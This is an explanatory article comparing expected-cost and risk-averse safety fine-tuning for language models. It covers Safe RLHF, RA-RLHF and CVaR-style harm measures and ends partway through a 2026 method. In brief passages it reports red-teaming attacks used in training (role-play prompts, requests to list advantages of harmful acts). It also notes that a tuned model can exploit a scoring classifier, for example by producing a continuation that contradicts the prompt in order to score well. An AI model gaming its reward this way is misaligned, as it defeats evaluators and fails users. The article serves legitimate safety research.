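# Comparing Risk-Averse and Expected-Cost Safety Methods for Language Models: How to Evaluate Them Fairly

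## What is being compared and how harm is scored

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers adjust a model that already answers questions so that it stops producing slurs, dangerous medical advice or instructions for weapons, while staying useful for everything else. The adjusted model still gives different answers to different people, and often to the same person asking twice. Its safety therefore depends on the distribution of its responses. Most are harmless, but a few are harmful, and some of those are much worse than others.

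Safety fine-tuning methods differ in which part of that spread they control. Expected-cost methods give every response a harm score and hold the average below a limit. Risk-averse methods put extra weight on the worst responses, or aim to limit the harm of each response separately. It is hard to decide which kind produces the safer model because common ways of scoring harm can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

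### Tuning with a reward model and a cost model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is π(y | x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with the complete response y. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to change these probabilities. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The resulting model is the reference model, π₀.

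People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each response y to a prompt x a reward R(x, y). Training fits these rewards to the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response y′ with probability σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The annotator is equally likely to pick either response when their rewards are equal, and picks the higher-scored one about 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 2. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

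When annotators give each response a single overall score, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant free of risk in all 14 harm categories, and then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The harmlessness data was used to train a cost model, C(x, y), which gives more harmful responses higher numbers.

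The safe and unsafe labels determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding 7 to every reward leaves every predicted preference the same, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning. Dai and colleagues therefore added terms to the cost model's training loss that push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it, so a cost above zero can count as a violation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives a cost-model loss that uses only comparisons, which leaves the position of zero arbitrary until someone supplies absolute labels. Anyone comparing violation rates from two papers has to check what determines zero in each cost model.

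The last component is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty for each response is β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), and its average over the tuned model's responses is β times the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀). If tuning makes a response ten times as likely, its reward falls by about 2.3β. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the tuned model close to the reference and to prevent it from over-optimising a reward model that may be inaccurate.

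Du and colleagues also give the formula for the best model under this penalty, which assigns each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). A small β lets the reward dominate, while a large one keeps the model close to the reference model. Because an exponential is never zero, every response that the reference model could give keeps some probability after tuning. Subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward makes harmful responses rarer, perhaps much rarer, but no finite multiple reduces their probability to zero.

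### Limiting the average or limiting the tail

The expected-cost problem, in the form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still treats as the standard one, is:

> maximise mean R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to mean C(x, y) ≤ τ

Both means are taken over prompts and the model's own sampled responses. The limit τ is often zero, and training enforces it with an automatically adjusted weight on the cost (the Lagrange multiplier).

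A risk-averse method can keep the first half of this problem and change the limit. One version replaces the mean by some tail measure ρ, a number that depends mostly or wholly on the worst responses:

> maximise mean R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to ρ(C) ≤ τ

The strictest version limits everything:

> maximise mean R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model can give

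Peng and colleagues call a model "expected safe" if it meets the average limit and "critically safe" if it meets the strict one. Every critically safe model is also expected safe, but an expected safe model may not be critically safe. Their counterexample has two responses, one with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of +5. The mean is −2.5, which is under the limit, yet half of the responses are unsafe. They use the term "safety compensation" for this effect, in which very harmless responses offset harmful ones in the average.

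The expected-cost school also starts from the strict limit. Dai and colleagues first state this limit as their actual goal, then relax it to a limit on the mean cost because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all potential responses. They also add a constant to the mean cost, which tightens the limit and is meant to control how likely harmful responses are. Du and colleagues relax the strict limit for much the same reason. The two schools therefore share an ideal that neither can reach, and they disagree about the best substitute for it, which arguing from definitions will not settle.

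Some risk-averse methods have no separate limit on cost. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) average the drift-penalised reward over the worst share of responses to each prompt, then maximise the average of that value across prompts. Their method treats low reward as the bad outcome, where other methods use high cost. Comparing such a method with an expected-cost one requires an independent harm score, because a low reward can come from a harmful answer or from a merely useless one.

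### Measures of harm

All the measures below use the same input, a set of sampled responses with a cost for each. From here on, a higher cost is always worse. Q(q) denotes the quantile function of these costs, so Q(0.9) is the smallest cost that at least 90% of the responses do not exceed.

The violation rate is the share of responses with C > 0, regardless of how far C is from zero.

Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile, VaR(α) = Q(α). It comes from finance, where it is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only a small share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, repeat the standard complaint that VaR ignores how severe the losses are. VaR at 0.9 marks where the worst 10% of cases begins, and it would be the same if everything beyond that point were a hundred times worse.

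Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the quantiles from that point upwards:

> CVaR(α) = (1/(1 − α)) · ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from α to 1

CVaR at 0.9 is the mean cost of the worst 10% of responses. With 100 responses, it is the average of the ten highest costs. With 25 responses, the worst 10% is two and a half responses, so the two highest costs count in full and the third-highest counts by half. Acerbi and Tasche, who call this quantity expected shortfall and show that it is the same as CVaR, prove that the average over the worst cases in a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows, even for distributions where the natural estimate of VaR keeps jumping between two values. They treat low values as losses and use α for the size of the tail. Liu and colleagues do the same with rewards, so a level of 0.1 in either paper corresponds to 0.9 here.

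There is an equivalent formula, from the work of Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, that matters for training:

> CVaR(α) = the minimum over s of: s + mean of max(C − s, 0)/(1 − α)

The number s acts as a threshold for the tail, and a training algorithm can adjust it together with the language model. Liu and colleagues do this with a small network that predicts the threshold for each prompt and risk level.

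A spectral risk measure generalises all this to a weighted average of the quantiles:

> M(C) = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

The weights w(q) must be non-negative, never fall as q rises, and integrate to 1. Acerbi (2001) introduced these spectral measures in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* and summarized the condition as "bigger weights to worse cases". Constant weights of 1 give the mean. Weights of 0 up to q = 0.9 and 10 beyond it give CVaR at 0.9, and w(q) = 2q gives a gentler, linear aversion to risk. VaR does not qualify, because it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on anything worse. Acerbi compared it to an investor who cares where the worst losses start but neglects the losses themselves. He also showed that every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

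Stochastic dominance avoids choosing weights. One model dominates another on safety if its costs are no higher at any quantile:

> Q₁(q) ≤ Q₂(q) for every q between 0 and 1

One model dominates another if, for every threshold, its cost exceeds that threshold no more often than the other's does. A model that passes this test also does at least as well on the mean, the violation rate, VaR at every level and every spectral measure. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) turns the textbook definition of dominance into a training objective. That definition calls the *larger* quantity dominant, so the direction has to be flipped for costs.

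Dominance often can't rank two models because neither dominates the other. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023), which ranked language models on toxicity and instruction following, used relaxed tests of dominance, with tolerances from 0.08 to 0.4, alongside the exact definition. Second-order dominance, a weaker relation, requires only that one model's CVaR be no higher than the other's at every level.

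### Three models with the same mean cost

Suppose three models each give ten responses. Model A's responses are all unremarkable. Model B gives nine very safe responses and one severely harmful one. Five of model C's responses slightly exceed the limit for acceptable harm.

| Model | Costs of the ten responses | Mean | Violation rate | VaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.9 | Spectral measure with w(q) = 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
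| A | ten of −2 | −2 | 0% | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | nine of −5, one of +25 | −2 | 10% | −5 | 25 | 0.7 |
| C | five of −5, five of +1 | −2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

All three models meet a mean-cost limit of zero by the same margin. B's violation rate is one-fifth of C's, but B is far more dangerous by CVaR. VaR at 0.9 ranks B as the safest of the three, even ahead of the model that has no violations.

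Model B also shows why the exact definition of CVaR matters with a finite sample. People often describe CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above VaR. For B, VaR is −5 and all ten costs are at or above −5, so this definition gives −2 instead of the correct 25. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives the right answer for B but leaves nothing to average for the other two models. These problems come from tied values, which are common in scores on a coarse grading scale.

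Changing the risk level does not reconcile the rankings. At 0.8, which averages the two worst responses, B scores 10 and C still scores 1. At 0.5 and every lower level, their scores are equal, at 1 for 0.5. B's CVaR is never below C's, and A's is never above either of them. Because spectral measures are mixtures of CVaRs, no spectral measure scores B lower than C, whatever its weights. The rankings disagree because one method counts violations and the other weighs them, so adjusting the weights cannot remove the disagreement. Strict dominance cannot settle the ranking either. The models have equal means, so a model with lower costs at some quantiles must have higher costs at others, and no model in the table dominates another.

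Model C is similar to a real model that Peng and colleagues used in their experiments. Before safety training began, that model's average cost was already below the threshold, yet nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

Whether B or C is worse depends on what the costs mean. If +1 is a rude remark and +25 is a workable recipe for poison, few people would choose B. But cost models do not measure damage. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two costs is the log-odds that an annotator ranks one response as more harmful than the other, and a cost of +5 already corresponds to a probability above 99% that the response is unsafe. An increase from +5 to +25 might reflect much more serious harm, or it might only be the network extrapolating.

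If a different cost model scored B's bad response +6 and left the other scores unchanged, the violation rate would stay at 10% and VaR at −5, but the mean would fall from −2 to −3.9 and CVaR from 25 to 6. B would still have the higher CVaR, but in less lopsided examples a change of scale can reverse the order. The violation rate depends only on which responses score above zero, while CVaR and the mean depend on the whole scale. The reliability of a claim of lower tail risk therefore depends on how well the scale measures severity.

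### Prompts, responses and severity

Pooling a model's ten costs hides which prompts produced them. In Model C's case, where 50% of the costs are violations, half of the prompts may be hard and always produce a cost of +1, while the other half always produce −5. Alternatively, every prompt may produce each cost half of the time. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by sampling each prompt many times and keeping the responses to each prompt together.

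| Measure | Half of the prompts always fail | Every prompt fails half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −2 | −2 |
| Violation rate | 50% | 50% |
| CVaR at 0.9 over all responses together | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.9 within each prompt, then the mean over prompts | −2 | 1 |
| Mean within each prompt, then CVaR at 0.9 over prompts | 1 | −2 |

The top three rows do not distinguish the cases, and the bottom two rank them in opposite orders, so the meaning of "risk-averse" depends on which of those two is used. The objective of Liu and colleagues, restated in costs instead of rewards, is the fourth row, which takes a tail average within each prompt and then an ordinary average over prompts. This prevents a good response from compensating for a bad response to the same prompt, but easy prompts can still compensate for hard ones. If each prompt has only one possible response, the objective is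 the mean.

If every prompt fails half of the time, someone who asks the same question ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. If half of the prompts always fail, asking again changes nothing, and a developer who finds the bad prompts knows what to repair. The way an experimenter generates text can hide one of these cases. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B, a small open model, partly because it gives varied responses to identical prompts. Yet for their plots of reward against cost, they used greedy search, which takes the most likely token at each step and so gives one fixed response per prompt. Those plots can show hard prompts, but they cannot show how often a prompt with a safe greedy response would produce an unsafe one under random sampling.

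Severity needs its own score because neither the number of prompts that fail nor the share of responses to each prompt that fail measures it. A hard prompt may produce only mild violations, and a prompt that is almost always safe may produce a catastrophic answer once in ten thousand attempts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, list rare, high-impact violations among the risks of alignment, but also model drift, meaning damage to abilities that the reference model had, and noise in the human judgements. A table of costs shows neither drift nor noise. Drift can show up as worse reasoning on harmless questions, which a harm score does not cover, and noisy judgements affect the cost model before it scores any responses.

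## Safe RLHF (2023): limiting average harm

Later safety methods often start from Safe RLHF and change one part of it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists one successor that replaces the limit on mean cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that uses a dominance condition instead. Many papers on these later methods also use the models, scoring networks and judging instructions that the Safe RLHF team released, so the details of the 2023 work affect comparisons made years later.

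### Labels and the cost model

Dai and colleagues took their labelling procedure, which has separate questions about helpfulness and harm, from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers. The dataset's 14 harm categories include hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse.

Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. That is still a lot of disagreement, given that the 70 annotators had passed an entry test that about 130 other candidates failed.

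The cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels together. Let y₁ be the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and y₂ the other one, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the training loss is:

> −mean log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − mean [log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) + log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))]

The first part of the loss is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The second part treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero. An unsafe answer adds about 0.13 to this second part if its cost is +2, and about 2.13 if its cost is −2.

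To see what the safety labels contributed, Dai and colleagues trained another network on the first-round harm comparisons alone. It correctly predicted 69.5% of the comparisons but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and no threshold on its scores separated safe answers from unsafe ones. The first-round cost model, trained with both parts of the loss, correctly predicted 74.47% of the comparisons and 95.62% of the safety labels.

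### The Lagrange multiplier

During tuning, the Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much the cost counts against the reward. The language model learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), which in effect tries to increase the average of this quantity:

> (R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y))/(1 + λ) − β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, while cost has four-fifths of the weight at λ = 4. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the combined score on a similar scale as λ changes, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model stays about as strong relative to that score.

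The algorithm alternates between updating the language model and updating λ:

> new ln λ = old ln λ + α · λ · (mean cost + d)

Here α is a step size, and the limit on the mean cost is −d. In the third round of training, α was 0.04, the limit was −3 and λ started at 1. Suppose the running average of the cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08, so the next update of the language model puts more weight on avoiding harm. If the running average is −5 instead, λ falls to about 0.92 and the next update puts more weight on helpfulness. Because the λ update changes ln λ, λ stays positive.

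This rule depends on the mean cost and the limit, not on how the costs are spread. Models A, B and C from the earlier table all have a mean cost of −2, so any given limit would change λ by the same amount for all three. A limit of 0 would lower it, and a limit of −3 would raise it.

### Why the limit applies to the average

Dai and colleagues gave up the strict limit because it is hard to enforce. Part of the difficulty is that training samples only two responses to each prompt. Across many prompts, the costs of those responses give a reasonable estimate of the mean cost, but they are weak evidence about the other responses the model could have given.

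Under a strict limit, the multiplier λ would also rise forever. It would increase whenever any violation remained possible, and the drift penalty keeps the probability of a harmful response above zero. Eventually the reward would have almost no effect on training.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of giving the cost too much weight. They trained seven models on R − ν · C, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of the starting model. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes but still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. A model that refuses everything can count as safe, so the team wanted λ to fall once the average cost was under the limit.

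This experiment is good evidence that an adjustable weight is convenient. It is weaker evidence that no fixed weight could do as well. Once λ settles, Safe RLHF optimises the same kind of weighted combination as training with a fixed weight, and none of the seven weights tested fell between 2 and 5. Du and colleagues later got strong results from a different training method with λ fixed at values from 1 to 4, but less than an hour of further training with an adjustable λ considerably improved their λ = 2 model.

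### Three rounds of training

The starting model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. It gave a mix of harmful and harmless answers, so it could improve a lot. In each round, the team gathered prompts, sampled three to six responses to each, had annotators label them, trained a new reward model and cost model, and then tuned the language model. Each round penalized drift from the previous round's model, so by the third round the penalty no longer kept the model close to Alpaca-7B.

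From the second round on, researchers also red-teamed the current model, attacking it by hand, and added the kinds of prompts that had succeeded. Some attacks asked the model to play a role, and others asked it to list the advantages of something harmful.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the end of the round | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
| Limit on the mean cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
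| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Red-teaming prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs, both safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Response pairs, one safe and one unsafe | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Response pairs, both unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

The pair counts describe the model at the start of each round, and they help to distinguish prompts that it usually answered unsafely from prompts that it only sometimes did. In round 1, about 51% of the responses in these pairs were unsafe. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about half of the pairs would have been mixed, with one safe and one unsafe response. Only 15% were, so the unsafe responses were concentrated on particular prompts. By round 3, equal risk would have made 20% of the pairs mixed, and 11% were. This suggests that a larger share of the remaining harm came from prompts that the model sometimes answered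 safely. The comparison is rough because the mix of prompts changed between rounds and each round included about 1,500 prompts unrelated to safety.

### The 2023 results

Dai and colleagues built their evaluation set from three sources: prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The violation rate can therefore fall sharply under a method that limits only average harm. The 2.45% figure does not measure how severe the harmful responses were.

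People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs. The team used the win rates to calculate Elo scores, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another based on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, a 240-point lead means winning about 80% of the time.

| Judge | Beaver-v3's gain in helpfulness over Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v3's gain in harmlessness over Alpaca-7B |
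|---|---|---|
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

Dai and colleagues call the two sets of judgements almost consistent. Both sets agree on the direction, but the helpfulness gains differ by 119 points, the difference between winning about 89% and about 80% of comparisons.

GPT-4's instructions also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, which the annotators had kept separate. The harmlessness instructions told GPT-4 to give higher marks to responses that followed the user's instructions, and to expect more helpful information from responses that were already safe. A polite refusal could therefore score lower on harmlessness than a safe answer with more content. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) still uses these instructions, with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4.

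The gains from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 reflect the whole procedure, which added new prompts, labels and scoring networks and tightened the limit along the way, so the Elo scores cannot isolate the effect of limiting the mean. Another experiment comes closer to isolating a single choice, although it changed both the labels and the training objective. Annotators relabeled the first-round responses with a single overall preference, and the team then ran ordinary RLHF on the result. Helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

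### The Beaver checkpoints

PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, released the three Beaver models as checkpoints, which are trained weights that others can download and run. Its *Beaver Model Card* describes the third-round model as a 6.74-billion-parameter chat assistant for studying safety, under a non-commercial licence. In the card's example, Alpaca-7B answers a question about laundering money with a list of methods, while all three Beaver models refuse in each of three attempts. The first-round model's card links to its reward model, its cost model and the preference data.

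Training a Beaver model takes a lot of money and time, which helps explain why other researchers download one instead. Dai and colleagues put the cost at around $70,000 for annotation and about $120,000 for training equipment. Each round took about three weeks of labelling and quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training.

"Safe RLHF" in a results table can therefore refer to different models. Peng and colleagues used Beaver-v1 as their baseline for Alpaca-7B, while Du and colleagues used Beaver-v3, which had two more rounds of data and a tighter limit. Both papers scored responses with PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward* (2023) and the matching first-round cost model. Peng and colleagues also used those two scorers to train their own model, which gave it an advantage in the evaluation. Beaver-v1 had a similar advantage, but Beaver-v3's last round of training used different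 scorers. Beaver-v3 still beat the main versions of Du and colleagues' method on the Safe RLHF test prompts, though they point out that Safe RLHF needs three trained models and much more memory.

Differences in training can be even larger. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) compares a single round of supervised training on 30,000 examples with Beaver, which was trained on a much larger dataset with several rounds of reinforcement learning and red-teaming. The single-round method reached a comparable harmlessness score. This result helps in choosing a training recipe on a small budget, but it cannot show which objective is better, because the data, training algorithm and number of rounds also differ.

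Researchers can remove most of these differences by retraining Safe RLHF themselves, from the same starting model as the new method and with the same prompts, reward model, cost model, drift penalty and amount of training. If only the limit on cost differs, a gap in the results is evidence about the limit. Even the starting model needs checking, because Dai and colleagues trace their Alpaca-7B to the first LLaMA, while Peng and colleagues and Du and colleagues describe the reproduced model as a descendant of Llama 2.

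Researchers who retrain Safe RLHF as a baseline may tune their own method carefully but leave the baseline at the code's default settings. The Beaver models' developers had more reason to make them perform well. Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from each training run, using a small human test and automatic scores, and kept those that had trained enough without over-optimising the reward. They selected checkpoints for the rival methods in their experiments the same way. A later paper gives Beaver an advantage if it compares a selected Beaver checkpoint with the last step of its own training run, and gives its own method an advantage if it selects among dozens of its own runs. A single downloaded checkpoint also doesn't show how much Safe RLHF's results vary between training seeds, which researchers can measure only by training it several times.

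## Risk-averse fine-tuning (2024): scoring the hardest prompts

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues objected in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) that Safe RLHF lets good responses offset bad ones in the average and needs two separate scoring networks. Their alternative, risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), has one reward model and no limit on cost. It differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in that, after scoring a batch of responses, it discards the best ones and trains on the rest.

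### How RA-RLHF selects responses

Training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate positive or non-toxic text. Each step then has four parts:

1. The model writes one response to each of 128 prompts.
2. A fixed reward model scores the responses.
3. The algorithm ranks the responses and keeps those with the lowest scores.
4. PPO updates the language model on the kept responses alone, using their reward minus the drift penalty.

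In terms of cost, with C = −R, the lowest rewards are the highest costs, and:

> mean of the lowest 40% of rewards = −(CVaR of the costs at 0.6)

Raising the left side is therefore the same as lowering CVaR. By the end of training, the algorithm kept the worst 40% of each batch for film reviews and the worst 20% for toxic comments, which correspond to CVaR at 0.6 and 0.8. These tails are wide for a method meant for rare, high-stakes events. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses would appear in only about one batch in eight, and in the film-review experiment it would be one of at least 52 responses kept from that batch.

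A model that trains only on its failures gets little information about how to succeed. The standard gradient estimate for CVaR weights each kept response by R − q, where R is the response's reward and q is the reward at which the tail begins. Every kept response has a reward at or below q, so the weight is never positive. The update can therefore only make those responses less likely, and it doesn't directly make good responses more likely.

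Chaudhary and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They used supervised training on positive text, so the model already produced some good responses. They also introduced the selection gradually, with a schedule adapted from Greenberg and colleagues' work on risk-averse reinforcement learning. In the film-review experiment, which had 194 steps, the first 30 steps used all 128 responses. The number then fell linearly to about 90 near step 107 and 52 at step 185, where it stayed for the last ten steps. Over the whole run, the model learned from about 73% of the responses it generated. The nominal level of 40% therefore describes only the end of training, and most of the run was much less risk-averse.

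### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both were already old in 2024, and neither was a chat assistant trained to refuse harmful requests. The models had to continue text whose opening might be hostile.

| Task | Opening text | Length of continuation | Goal | Training and test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film review, up to 64 tokens | Up to 48 tokens | Positive sentiment | 25,000 and 25,000 |
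| Jigsaw | Comment from a Wikipedia talk page, up to 8 tokens | Up to 32 tokens | Low toxicity | 36,973 and 7,708 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Web text, up to 32 tokens | 32 tokens | Low toxicity | 57,983 and 8,698 |

A public sentiment classifier supplied the reward for the first task, and a public toxicity classifier supplied it for the other two. The same classifiers scored the test results, so a model that learned to exploit a classifier's mistakes would have looked better than it was.

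Ordinary RLHF, started from the same supervised model, was the closest baseline. The others were the supervised model itself, the untuned model, the untuned model with an instruction such as "generate non-toxic text" before the prompt, and two published methods, DExperts and Quark. DExperts uses an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model to adjust token probabilities during generation. Quark fine-tunes a model to unlearn undesirable behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues used Quark's released checkpoints, which have 762 million parameters, so the comparison with Quark also varies model size.

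The main results cover only hard prompts, meaning those that the classifier scores at or below a cutoff of −2.5 for sentiment and +5 for non-toxicity. The table gives the average score of the continuations, where higher is better. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training seeds.

| GPT-2 model | IMDB | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
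| Supervised | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RA-RLHF has the best score in every column. On the two toxicity tasks, its lead over RLHF is several times larger than variation between seeds could easily explain. The film-review result is weaker because the gap of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error, and three seeds per method are too few to show whether the difference is real.

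Averages over all prompts are available for two experiments, each with one seed:

| | GPT-J on IMDB, all prompts | GPT-J on IMDB, hard prompts | GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, all prompts | GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.06 | −2.67 | 3.58 | 1.62 |
| RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 4.29 | 2.44 |
| RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 4.58 | 2.83 |

In the GPT-J runs, memory limits forced a batch size of 8 and the use of a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model. A 24-hour limit on computing time restricted training to 70% of the data.

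In both experiments RA-RLHF also beats RLHF on the overall average. This is surprising because RLHF is designed to maximise that average, so RA-RLHF might have been expected to gain on hard prompts and lose a little elsewhere. Hard prompts may leave more room for improvement, in which case concentrating on them would speed up learning in a short run. Alternatively, RA-RLHF may have drifted further from the reference model, since the rewards in the table exclude the drift penalty. In the tuning experiments on film reviews, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and then 1.76 as the final share of kept responses fell from 40% to 30% and then 20%, which fits either explanation. Longer RLHF runs, or RLHF runs with a weaker drift penalty, would help separate the effect of risk aversion from these alternatives.

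### Hard prompts and bad responses

In slides about the method, Chaudhary and colleagues object that maximising an expectation "does not tackle the worst case prompts". In keeping with that concern, they sort the test prompts by the prompts' own sentiment or toxicity and plot the average score of the continuations across the range. RA-RLHF scores higher than RLHF throughout, most clearly on the most negative or toxic prompts, which is useful evidence for anyone who expects hostile input.

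Results on the hardest prompts are weaker evidence about the worst responses, because many of those responses can follow ordinary prompts. Suppose a test has 100 hostile prompts and 900 ordinary ones, and a model gives toxic continuations to 20 of the hostile prompts and 36 of the ordinary ones. If training cuts the hostile figure to 5 and changes nothing else, toxic continuations fall by three-quarters on the hostile prompts but only from 56 to 41 overall.

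Even within the hard group, the tables report only averages, not a CVaR of the continuations' own scores, so occasional continuations that are much worse may not show up. The toxicity threshold may also not isolate a small group. Half of the test prompts in the two toxicity tasks came from text labelled as non-toxic, and GPT-2's continuations on RealToxicityPrompts averaged 3.58 over all prompts, already below the cut-off of +5.

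The evaluation doesn't match the training procedure either. During training, the algorithm ranks responses across the whole batch, with one response per prompt, so a toxic continuation of a harmless sentence can enter the tail. A prompt that nearly always leads to a bad response will often be in the tail, but the algorithm can't distinguish a hard prompt from an unlucky sample. Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF as having the same objective as their own method, a tail average within each prompt. That objective needs many responses to each prompt, but the 2024 algorithm collected only one.

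### Why the study is not a test of Safe RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues discuss Safe RLHF but do not use it as a baseline. Their main baseline, RLHF, maximises expected reward with no separate limit on cost. The experiments therefore compare optimising the average of a single score with optimising its lower tail. They cannot show whether optimising the tail works better than limiting average harm.

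The tasks also lack the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Safe RLHF was meant to manage, because the classifier's score is the only thing being optimized. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they studied text generation, not question answering, and present it as groundwork for applications such as conversational AI.

Their quality checks measure something narrower than helpfulness. Perplexity is the effective number of words a model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. On film reviews, it was 43.96 for untuned GPT-2, 44.32 after RLHF and 47.39 after RA-RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues take this small increase as a sign that RA-RLHF still writes coherently. But they calculated perplexity on a fixed set of positive human-written reviews, so it measures how well each model predicts other people's text. A model could score well and still write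 poor continuations.

A diversity measure divides the number of distinct words, word pairs or three-word sequences in the generated text by the text's length. On film reviews, RLHF scored 0.887, 0.966 and 0.945 on the three versions, and RA-RLHF scored 0.874, 0.966 and 0.947. RA-RLHF also generated about as many tokens as RLHF, or more. Together, these results rule out the crudest way to earn a high sentiment score, which is to repeat a word like "great".

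A continuation can score well even if it contradicts the prompt. One prompt in the paper is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". In the RA-RLHF model's continuation, the acting was fantastic and the writer would watch the film over and over. The prompt scored −2.99, the RLHF continuation −1.50 and the RA-RLHF continuation +0.69. The classifier scores the change of tone highly, but someone who wanted help finishing that review would have little use for the RA-RLHF continuation.

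### One model with an adjustable risk level

RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each risk level. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can change the level when using the model. A level of 0.2 refers to the worst 20% of possible responses to a prompt.

The original weights stay frozen. Training adds five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network sets the mix of the five according to the risk level. On Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this increases the parameter count by 1.05% and training time by about 8%.

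Each training step takes 8 prompts, assigns each a risk level of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and samples 32 responses per prompt. The update moves the predicted threshold for each prompt's tail in proportion to:

> 1 − (share of responses below the threshold)/(risk level)

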